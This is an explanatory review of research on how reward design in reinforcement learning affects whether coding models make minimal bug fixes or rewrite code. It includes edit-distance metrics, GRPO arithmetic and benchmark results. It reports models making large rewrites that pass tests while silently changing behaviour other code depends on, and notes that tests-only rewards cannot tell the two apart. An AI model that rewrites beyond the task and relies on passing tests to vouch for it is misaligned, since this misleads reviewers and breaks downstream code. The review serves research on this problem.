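# How reward design affects whether coding models make small edits or rewrite code

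## Edits, tests and training rewards

Coding models are language models that write and change computer programs. Much of the work people give them is fixing bugs in existing programs. Developers often finish training these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests. A fix can pass its tests whether it changes one character or rewrites the whole program, and a reward based only on test results is the same in both cases. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much models change the code when they fix bugs, and have tried rewards that favour small changes. Most of that work concerns bugs inside single functions.

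Here is such a function, in Python. It should count the scores that reach a cutoff.

```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > cutoff:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A score equal to the cutoff ought to count, and the operator `>` leaves it out. The correct operator is `>=`. One repair changes the operator and nothing else:

```python
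        if s >= cutoff:
```

Another replaces the whole body:

```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    return sum(1 for s in scores if s is not None and s >= cutoff)
```

A test might call the function with scores 40, 50 and 60 and a cutoff of 50, and check that it returns 2. The faulty version returns 1, while both repairs return 2.

In most software teams, a second developer reviews a change before it is merged. Reviewing the one-token repair means reading one line. For the rewrite, the reviewer has to check that the new expression counts the same things as the old loop, and also notice that it skips missing scores (`None` in Python), where the old function stopped with an error. Skipping them may be right, but the team may have relied on the error to learn that a score was missing. No test covers this case, so the reviewer can only catch the difference by reading the code carefully.

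In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) showed three developers 100 pairs of passing repairs, with the models' names hidden, and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. When a majority chose one repair, it was the smaller edit 94.8% of the time. The sample was small and the three volunteers knew the researchers personally, though they were unanimous on 77 of the 100 pairs. The rewrite above is mild compared with the paper's opening example, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line bug by deleting five lines and inserting 60. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

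Over-editing means changing more code than the task requires in a repair that passes its tests. Under-editing means leaving out changes the task requires; the clearest example is returning the faulty function unchanged. The minimal fix, here the one-token repair, is the smallest known change that makes the program correct. Researchers usually judge a model's edit by comparing it with a reference patch, a correct change they already have because a developer wrote it or because they planted the bug themselves and can reverse it.

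### Measuring the size of an edit

Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The unit can be a character, a token or a line. A token here is a unit of Python: a name, a keyword, a number, an operator or a bracket. (Language models read and write word fragments that also go by the name of tokens, and the two do not line up exactly.)

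The five lines of the faulty body hold 3, 5, 5, 3 and 2 tokens, 18 in all. The one-token repair substitutes `>=` for `>`, so its distance is 1. The body of the rewrite happens to have 18 tokens too. The cheapest route from the faulty body to the rewrite goes like this:

| Faulty body | Rewrite | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `return sum ( 1` | 3 substitutions, 1 insertion |
| `for s in scores` | `for s in scores` | none |
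| `:` | (nothing) | 1 deletion |
| `if s` | `if s` | none |
| `> cutoff : total += 1 return total` | `is not None and s >= cutoff )` | 8 substitutions |

The total is 13. The word `cutoff` appears on both sides of the last row, but matching the two copies would add more insertions and deletions than it would remove.

The one-token repair has a distance of 1 when counted in lines, because it changes one line. The rewrite has a distance of 5, because it keeps the `def` line, replaces one body line and deletes four.

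Raw counts are hard to compare between short and long functions, so researchers divide them by length, though not all by the same length. Zhu and colleagues divide by the token count of the longer of the two bodies. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count lines and divide by the number of lines in the faulty program.

| | Tokens, raw | Tokens, divided by longer body | Lines, raw | Lines, divided by faulty program |
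|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token repair | 1 | 1/18 = 0.06 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Rewrite | 13 | 13/18 = 0.72 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The token version can never exceed 1, but the line version gives 3.3 when twenty entirely new lines replace a six-line function. A score of 0.6 may therefore describe quite different edits in different papers.

Researchers disagree about which unit to use when measuring the size of an edit. Ke and colleagues argue that counting tokens understates changes in meaning (turning `a = b` into `a = c` changes one token of three but the entire effect of the statement) and that developers review code line by line because their tools display changes that way. Zhu and colleagues prefer tokens to characters so that long variable names do not inflate the count. A token count also distinguishes a slightly edited line from a replaced one. The choice seems to matter less in practice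 than in theory, since the ranking of training methods stayed the same when Ke and colleagues rescored their repairs of Verilog (a language for describing hardware) by tokens. Both groups remove comments and formatting before measuring, because otherwise a model that only adds explanatory comments would appear to make large edits.

Ke and colleagues concede that dividing by length has a drawback. Changing one line out of three gives the same ratio as changing ten out of thirty, though the ten lines are surely more work to review.

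### Whole functions and patches

A model can deliver a repair in two forms. It can write out the entire function again, changed lines and unchanged lines alike, or it can write a patch, which lists only the lines to remove and the lines to add. As a patch, the one-token repair is two lines long:

```diff
-        if s > cutoff:
+        if s >= cutoff:
```

The patch for the rewrite removes five lines and adds one.

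Zhu and colleagues and Ke and colleagues both ask for the whole function, so a small edit doesn't reduce how much the model has to write. Counting the `def` line, the repaired function is 26 Python tokens long after either the one-token repair or the rewrite. The model has to reproduce every line that should stay the same, and it may change any of them as it does so. A patch leaves any code outside the edit unchanged.

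A patch that misquotes the surrounding code cannot be applied. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *SWE-bench* that only 43% of the patches from Claude 2, a leading model of that year, could be applied. Ke and colleagues expect patches to be the normal form of output for files and whole projects, and their method to work there too, but they did not test it. Results on whole-function output are therefore weak evidence about a model that edits a large project through patches.

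### How tests judge code

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares what comes out with what should. A repair normally counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task. The usual summary is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass all tests. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them pass, then

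$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and for *k* = 1 this shrinks to *c*/*n*. Ke and colleagues take 20 attempts per task, so a task with 15 passing attempts has a pass@1 of 0.75. The size of the edits appears nowhere in the formula.

The best-known test of this kind on real software is SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues built from 2,294 problems in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that a developer has since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its change is then checked with tests it never sees. Some of these fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check that the problem is gone. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else broke.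 *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official scoring as all-or-nothing, so a partial fix counts the same as no fix.

These tasks are bigger than the example above, with the developers' changes averaging 32.8 lines across three functions and 1.7 files. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately allow solutions that look nothing like the developers'.

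SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of 500 SWE-bench problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, and that the company discarded 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other defects. The subset became a standard benchmark for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Every leading model the company probed could also reproduce the developer's fix, or details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

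Two of these defects are relevant to edit size. First, a model that remembers the developer's fix can produce a short patch from memory, so a small edit on this benchmark does not necessarily show that the model tends to make small edits. Second, the scoring runs only the test files that the developer touched. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that these files do not necessarily cover everything a patch can affect. The more code a patch changes, the more of it these tests are likely to miss.

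### Four ways to train a model on repairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Each training example pairs a prompt, such as a faulty function, with a target, such as the corrected function, and training raises the probability of each successive token of the target. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own models this way, using the developers' patches as targets. They collected some 19,000 issues and trained on about 10,000 after dropping the longest. The size of the edits comes entirely from the examples, so if every target is a minimal fix, the model is trained to make minimal fixes. When the target is the whole function, the model is mostly trained to copy, since 25 of the 26 tokens in the one-token repair already appear in the prompt.

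In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a filter discards the bad ones (those that fail a test, for example), and supervised fine-tuning runs on the rest. Every remaining answer counts equally, and the discarded ones have no influence, so the model never learns what to avoid. If the filter checks only the tests, it keeps both the one-token repair and the rewrite. A stricter filter can also rank the passing answers by edit distance and keep the smallest, as Zhu and colleagues do.

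Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. The data only needs to record which answer is better, not by how much. The two repairs of `count_passes` would make a good pair, with the one-token repair preferred. A pair made of a passing and a failing answer doesn't reliably teach the model to prefer smaller edits, because the passing answer might be the larger edit.

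Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward. Training makes answers above the group's average reward more likely and those below it less likely. The group had 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, and 8 in those of Ke and colleagues. The group's average replaces the second network that earlier methods trained to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer. To prevent abrupt changes in the model, GRPO limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy. Unlike rejection-sampled fine-tuning, GRPO draws fresh answers from the model as it changes and trains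 it to make failed answers less likely.

### The advantage of a passing repair

How hard GRPO pushes on an answer depends on the answer's advantage. For answer *i* with reward $r_i$ in a group of rewards $\mathbf{r}$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage, the copied tokens as well as the changed ones.

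Suppose the model writes four answers to the `count_passes` problem, and two of them pass all the tests. With a tests-only reward, which is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Answer | Token edit distance | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `>` to `>=` | 1 | pass | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
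| Rewrites the body | 13 | pass | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| Changes `>` to `<` | 1 | fail | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| Returns the code unchanged | 0 | fail | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |

(Some software computes the standard deviation with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which turns ±1 into ±0.87 and changes nothing else.)

The one-token repair and the rewrite get the same advantage. The usual GRPO objective also averages over the length of each answer, which gives each token in a long answer less weight, but these two answers are equally long, so the averaging favors neither. The smallest edit in the group is the unchanged code, which fails, so rewarding only small edit size would teach the model to under-edit.

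Edit size can change during training even if passing rewrites and passing local changes receive equal advantages. Training reinforces only answers the model writes, so if rewrites pass more often than local changes, it reinforces rewriting more often. Ke and colleagues saw edits grow when the reward depended only on tests.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters a good deal once the reward also depends on edit size. Suppose all four answers in a group pass, two of them small repairs and two of them rewrites. Under the tests-only reward, every answer scores 1, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If each rewrite instead loses 0.01 points, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99. The standard deviation is then 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, as large a contrast as between passing and failing in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*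 (2025) describes the general effect, that advantages grow when the answers to a question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In the table's mixed group, the same penalty makes little difference, with the one-token repair at +1.01 and the rewrite at +0.99. A size penalty therefore mainly affects training on problems the model can already solve, almost regardless of how small the penalty is.

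## How much current models rewrite when a small fix would do

Researchers can only tell whether a model changed more code than necessary if they know how small the fix could have been. Bugs from real projects rarely come with that information, because a developer's patch may also include unrelated cleanup. In 2026, two research groups avoided this problem by inserting bugs into correct programs and treating the reversal of each bug as the minimal fix.

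### Planted bugs in 400 functions

Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct solutions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that come with solutions and tests, and corrupted each in one or two places. They used 14 kinds of change, such as turning `<` into `<=`, moving a slice by one position, flipping `True` to `False` and swapping `max` for `min`. They kept a corrupted function only if it failed its tests. The resulting functions resemble the faulty `count_passes`. They are short, averaging 10.4 lines of executable code, and the fixes are tiny. Half of the tasks need a change to a single token, and none needs changes on more than two lines.

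Their main measure is the excess edit distance. Write *C* for the corrupted function, *G* for the function after the reference patch, *M* for the model's repair, and *d* for the length-normalized token edit distance. Then

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

*E* is 13/18 − 1/18 = 0.67 for the rewrite of `count_passes` and 0 for the one-token repair. *E* can be slightly negative when a model finds a fix even smaller than the reversal. Zhu and colleagues average *E* over passing repairs only, so a model can't improve its score by returning the code unchanged. But this means each model's average covers a different set of tasks, and a weak model's average may cover mostly easy ones.

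A short patch can still make code harder to follow, so they also report added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score that increases with each branch or loop, and increases more when one is nested inside another. Putting `if not scores: return 0` at the top of `count_passes` adds 1, while a new `if` inside the loop adds 2. Added complexity is the score of the model's repaired code minus the score of the code after the reference patch.

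Edit distance seems to reflect what reviewers care about better than added complexity does. The three developers who compared pairs of repairs also judged which one was more faithful to the original code, and the majority chose the one with the smaller excess distance 96.9% of the time. When the two repairs differed in added complexity, the developers found the one that added less easier to review 72.7% of the time.

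### Results for current models

The benchmark covers 50 settings, each a model with reasoning turned on or off. With reasoning on, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The table shows seven settings, all with reasoning on. The last column gives the excess distance after the researchers added a request to preserve the original code.

| Model | pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added complexity | Excess, asked to preserve |
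|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.72 | 0.39 | 2.31 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.5 changes four times as much code beyond the necessary fix as Claude Opus 4.7 does. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, that is about 33 extra tokens for GPT-5.5 and 8 for Claude Opus 4.7.

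Weak debugging can't fully explain over-editing, although the models that pass most often also tend to edit least. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 and the older Kimi K2.5 both pass 77.0% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4's average excess is 0.33 and Kimi's is 0.14.

The differences between developers are fairly stable from one model to the next. Every OpenAI model in the benchmark, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, has an excess of about 0.30 or more. Anthropic's figures fell from 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to between 0.06 and 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 is about the same.

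Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models five attempts each at fixing an off-by-one error in a function that processes a curve. Among the models that passed every time, the typical patch ranged from 2 inserted lines to 60, so the bug did not require a large rewrite. GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled the curve.

Edits that large are uncommon. In a larger run with five versions of every task and five models, 8,195 repairs passed. A third of these were no larger than the reference patch, and about half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 530 (6.5%) had an excess of 0.5 or more, and GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of those.

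The request, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function," may have increased the excess rewriting for all the models, because a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add things. It doesn't explain the differences between models, since they all got the same wording.

### Reasoning, model size and the kind of bug

Zhu and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps models fix a fault and leave the rest of the code alone. They compared models with reasoning on and off, using only the tasks that both versions solved. Under the plain request, reasoning made edits slightly smaller for most models but slightly larger for Claude Opus 4.7. Its effect on complexity was less consistent, with a decrease for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 and a substantial increase for GPT-5.5. When the request also asked models to preserve the existing code, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Sonnet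 4.6 and made DeepSeek V3.2 worse on both measures.

In the full results, which are not restricted to shared tasks, GPT-5.4 passed less often with reasoning than without it (72.3% against 77.0%), and its excess was higher (0.39 against 0.33).

Larger models don't always rewrite less, either. The researchers tested the Qwen2.5-Coder family, open models from Alibaba that range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Bigger models generally passed more tests, but the excess distance of their passing repairs rose again from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The figures for the smallest models are not very informative, because those models rarely produce a passing repair to measure.

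How much models over-edit depends a good deal on the kind of bug. Wrong slice bounds, such as `x[1:b]` instead of `x[0:b]`, led to the largest edits, with an average excess of 0.353, even though models fixed them more often (87.4%) than any other bug that caused large edits. Wrong list indices came next at 0.244, and wrong comparison operators, the bug in `count_passes`, averaged 0.210. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models treat a wrong index or condition as a sign of deeper problems, so they also add checks for empty lists and bad input. This guess fits what the extra code contains.

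### What the extra code does

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 list types of over-editing and then label the 530 repairs with the largest excess. A repair can belong to several types, so the shares total more than 100%.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Asked to correct one guard, GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing, handling for several input types and new plot labels |
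| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again from scratch | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved CPU measurements as one JSON array, where the original wrote one record per line |
| Feature accretion: extra plotting or reporting | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added an analytic curve, a legend and a grid to a plot |
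| Dependency fallback: backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a fixed list of common words as a backup |

Maintainers should worry most about contract drift, where a rewrite changes behavior that other code relies on. The tests passed, but any other program that reads those CPU measurements line by line will break. The rewrite of `count_passes` has a smaller version of this problem because it skips missing scores that used to cause an error.

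To check the labels, which a language model had assigned, the researchers had five models, including GPT-5.5, label a separate sample of 500 repairs. The models mostly agreed, but their agreement on contract drift was only moderate (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The share for contract drift, the most damaging type, is therefore the least certain. The order of the two most common types depends on GPT-5.5's repairs. Without them, defensive generalization drops to 53.0% and data-flow rewrites rise to 69.7%.

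A large excess could also mean that the model found a valid but longer fix. One annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs with a high excess, without seeing which model wrote them. They found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and couldn't decide on 4. Excluding the undecided cases, 82.3% had unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). So roughly one in six high-excess repairs may be fine, though this estimate relies on one person's judgement.

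### Asking the model to keep the code

The preservation request adds the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt and changes nothing else. With it, excess fell in every one of the 50 settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and added complexity fell by 26.6%.

The pass rate also rose, by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%. It improved in 40 of the 50 settings, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. This result gives teams little reason to worry that asking for small repairs will produce fewer correct ones.

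The models that rewrote the most code changed the most when asked to keep their edits small. GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 0.30 to 0.16, which is still twice what Claude Opus 4.7 scored without being asked. Opus barely changed when asked because its edits were already small.

Stricter wording works better still, at least on the one model where Zhu and colleagues tried it. They gave Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model, several versions of the instruction:

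| Instruction | pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.790 | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.803 | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.813 | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.808 | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 0.793 | 0.024 |

Limiting edits to three lines produced the smallest edits but lost most of the gain in correctness. The limit also suits this benchmark particularly well, because no fix in it touches more than two lines. On a bug that needs a ten-line fix, the same limit would push the model to change too little.

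### Scoring each edited line

Edit distance measures how large an edit is but not which parts of it were needed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), by Chai, Zhu (a different Zhu), Wang and colleagues, introduces line-by-line scores that give partial credit when a program has several bugs.

Chai and colleagues first tried creating bugs with mechanical changes of the kind Zhu and colleagues use, but leading models scored at least 90% on both passing and precision, which left little to compare. They then asked GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take correct programs from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and introduce one hard bug by adding, deleting or changing a line. They kept the bugs that made tests fail and combined up to four of them in a program, at least three lines apart to keep them independent. They then removed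 the programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly, which left 5,751 programs with single-line bugs.

Each bug in a program gets its own trial. The scoring software takes the faulty program, applies the known fixes for all the other bugs, puts in the model's edit for this one, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has fixed this bug. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the model fixed bug *i* and 0 otherwise, $|E_i|$ the number of lines in the known fix, $|\hat{E}|$ the number of lines the model edited in total, and *k* the number of bugs. Then

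$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\,|E_i| \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

Recall is the share of bugs the model fixed. Precision is roughly the share of its edited lines that were needed to fix them. On the original `count_passes` bug, the one-token repair edits only the one line that needs to change, so its precision is 1. The rewrite edits five lines when one is enough, so its precision is 1/5 = 0.2. Both fix the bug, so both have a recall of 1.

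Now take a version with two bugs, a wrong starting value and a wrong increment:

```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    total = 1
    for s in scores:
        if s >= cutoff:
            total += 2
    return total
```

Suppose a model corrects the first line of the body to `total = 0`, misses `total += 2`, and unnecessarily changes the last line to `return int(total)`. Only one of the two lines it edited needed changing, so precision is 1/2. It fixed one of the two bugs, so recall is also 1/2. The program still fails its tests, so a score based on tests alone would be 0, the same as if the model had changed nothing.

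The published figures use a slightly more lenient version of this formula. For single-line bugs, a model can earn credit for up to two more lines than the known fix takes, if the tests fail without them. This allows for sound fixes that are slightly longer.

Unlike excess edit distance, precision averages over all repairs, including failed ones, and gives no credit for an edit that doesn't fix its bug. Low precision can therefore result from over-editing or from missing bugs, and recall helps distinguish the two.

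### High pass rates with low precision

In these runs the prompt told models to make minimal edits, to avoid writing a new solution and to leave correct lines alone. The results are closer to what a careful user would get than to default behaviour. Five of the nine models:

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Passes all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
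| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

GPT-5.1-Codex's pass rate is almost six points higher than Qwen3-Coder's, but its precision is 26 points lower. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking has the highest pass rate of all nine models and the second-lowest precision. Missed bugs explain little of the gap in precision, since these models differ much less in recall.

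Removing easy programs lowers the absolute scores. On the full set of 7,589 programs, GPT-5.1-Codex has a precision of 50.3%, though it still ranks last.

A program that passes all its tests should have no planted bugs left, so recall should be at least as high as the pass rate, but for GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking it is lower. Chai and colleagues examined passing repairs with imperfect recall and found that in 70% of them the fix was correct, but the model had restructured the code so much that the software couldn't match its edits to the bugs. A model that rewrites heavily can therefore lose credit for bugs it fixed, which lowers its precision as well as its recall. The gap in precision is real, but these matching failures account for part of it.

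### Larger bugs and whole repositories

Single-line bugs are a special case, so Chai and colleagues built another set of 484 programs with bugs that span several neighbouring lines. Of these, 256 are programs of more than 35 lines with bugs of up to four lines. The other 228 are files of 110 to 1,222 lines from real software projects, with bugs of up to 30 lines. They also tested newer models on this set.

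| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Passes all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.5 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The clearest comparison in either benchmark is between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have almost the same pass rate and fix almost the same share of bugs, but Gemini's precision is 17 points higher. GPT-5.5 is far more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex, so OpenAI's models have also improved on this measure.

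GPT-5.5 also edits more than Claude Opus 4.7 in both benchmarks, despite their different bugs, prompts and metrics. Opus has a higher pass rate than GPT-5.5 on the small planted bugs of Zhu and colleagues but a much lower one here, so the difference in editing style seems more consistent than the difference in ability.

The evidence on real projects is limited because all 228 programs come from 32 files in six projects. The published scores also pool these programs with the shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the bugs for the project files, which may make those bugs easier or harder for it to fix.

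### When the model can run the tests

Developers increasingly use coding agents, which run the code, read the error messages and try again. This feedback might help a model find the exact fault. Chai and colleagues tried two setups on 500 of the single-line programs. In the first, a model whose repair failed got up to three more attempts and could see its earlier ones. In the second, it got up to three attempts with access to the tests and error messages.

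Both setups raised pass rates and recall, but precision stayed flat or fell in most cases, and it was often lower with test feedback than without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the agents, at roughly 50%.

The researchers conclude that a failed test prompts models to rewrite more of the code. The design of the loop probably contributes too. Because it stops as soon as a repair passes, the model has a reason to change more after a failure but no reason to make a passing repair smaller. A reward based only on tests also gives no incentive to keep passing repairs small.

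### Without the instruction to edit minimally

Chai and colleagues also tested models on 500 programs after removing the instructions about minimal edits, so the prompt only asked them to debug the code. Precision fell sharply for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was nearly the most precise with those instructions, dropped 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder scored below 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 20%.

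So a good part of what looks like precise debugging comes from following the prompt. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect from the preservation clause in their experiments, though the drop may well look larger here because the strict prompt contains several explicit prohibitions. In both benchmarks, models still differ widely when given the instruction. Users who don't ask for small edits can expect much larger ones from most models.

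### How far to trust the precision scores

Annotators with more than five years of Python experience rated how targeted repairs were from 1 to 5, and their ratings followed the precision scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Chai and colleagues also inspected 240 imperfect repairs by hand. Among those that passed the tests and fixed every bug but lost precision, 66.8% changed lines that were already correct, for example by renaming variables or reordering statements. Another 13.7% had a correct fix that was longer than necessary, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 7.8% rewrote the whole program. In the remaining 1.9%, the edit counted as unnecessary fixed a real bug that was in the original solution before any bugs were planted.

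Redundant checks are much rarer in Chai and colleagues' results than the 64.2% that Zhu and colleagues report for defensive generalization. The two figures are compatible because Zhu and colleagues labelled only the most extreme repairs and allowed several labels for each, while Chai and colleagues looked at repairs with any loss of precision, from models told to edit minimally.

Of the repairs that failed their tests but contained some correct edits, 39.2% had fixed every planted bug and broken something else. This may explain why the preservation clause raised pass rates, because a model that changes fewer correct lines has fewer chances to break them.

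Over-editing may also hide errors from the tests. Chai and colleagues took 216 repairs that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the known fix, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with more extensive hidden tests. LeetCode rejected only four. Those four had a lower average precision than the accepted repairs (0.25 against 0.45), as one would expect if over-editing hides errors, but four cases can't prove much.

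It is less clear that planted bugs resemble the ones people make. The researchers showed experts a mix of programs from their own benchmark and from DebugBench, an older collection, and asked which bugs were natural. The experts were right 55% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, the paper describes DebugBench as a synthetic, human-validated benchmark, so the experts may have been comparing two sets of artificial bugs. The models' behaviour did carry over to DebugBench. On 40 of its programs, GPT-5.1-Codex again had the lowest precision of three models (61.9%), although it passed the tests most often (90.0%).

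### Newer models

Neither paper covers the models released in September 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Snorkel AI, which builds data and benchmarks for AI, lists both models on a code quality leaderboard. Its benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints and tracks how bloated and verbose a codebase becomes as an agent works on it. It has no minimal fixes to compare the agent's edits with, so it doesn't measure how much a model rewrites when a small fix would do.

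At medium effort, Astra and Opus 5.5 have nearly the same bloat ratio (0.701 and 0.700), but Astra's code is less verbose (0.229 against 0.347). At the highest effort setting, Astra improves to 0.559 for bloat and 0.158 for verbosity, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.658 and 0.376. These numbers don't suggest that OpenAI's latest model writes more superfluous code than Anthropic's. The leaderboard doesn't measure whether Astra still rewrites a function to fix one operator.

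### Why these models rewrite

Both benchmarks measure finished models, and the companies behind the leading ones don't disclose enough about their training to explain the differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models misread the task and behave as if the user wanted robust code rather than a repair. The effect of the preservation clause fits this, since most models can make smaller edits when asked, but it doesn't explain how they came to make larger ones by default.

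Chai and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training cause the unnecessary rewriting, and they call for rethinking those stages. But they tested only one other explanation, that a model remembers the published solution and reproduces it. To check this, they had language models rephrase the correct solutions before planting bugs, so that the remembered text no longer matched. If memory were the main cause, precision should have dropped, but it rose slightly, from 73.0% to about 76%.

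The consistent differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that something in training affects how much they rewrite. Possible causes include a reward based only on passing tests, the example answers a company uses for fine-tuning, and human raters who prefer thorough-looking code. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in all of them at once. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need to train the same model under different rewards and measure its edits before and after, as Zhu and colleagues later did with a small open model.

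## What training on test results alone does to edit size

Reinforcement learning on test results usually makes a model pass more tests, and in several experiments it also made the passing repairs larger. The clearest evidence comes from Ke and colleagues, who trained two small open models with a tests-only reward and measured their edits before and after training. Later runs on other models gave more mixed results.

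### Four runs with a tests-only reward

Ke and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They trained each version separately on Python and Verilog, for four runs in total.

The models created their own training bugs. Each got a correct program, a description of the problem it solves, and a prompt to add subtle bugs that are hard to find and fix. The researchers kept four of the 32 versions of each program, chosen so that the two most similar of the four differed as much as possible. They then dropped any version that still passed its tests. This left 10,242 faulty Python programs, made from 2,869 LeetCode problems, and 11,200 faulty Verilog programs, made from 3,033 tasks.

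During training, the model received a problem description and a faulty program and wrote eight complete repaired programs, which GRPO compared. The prompt was to fix the code so that it solves the problem, with no mention of small edits.

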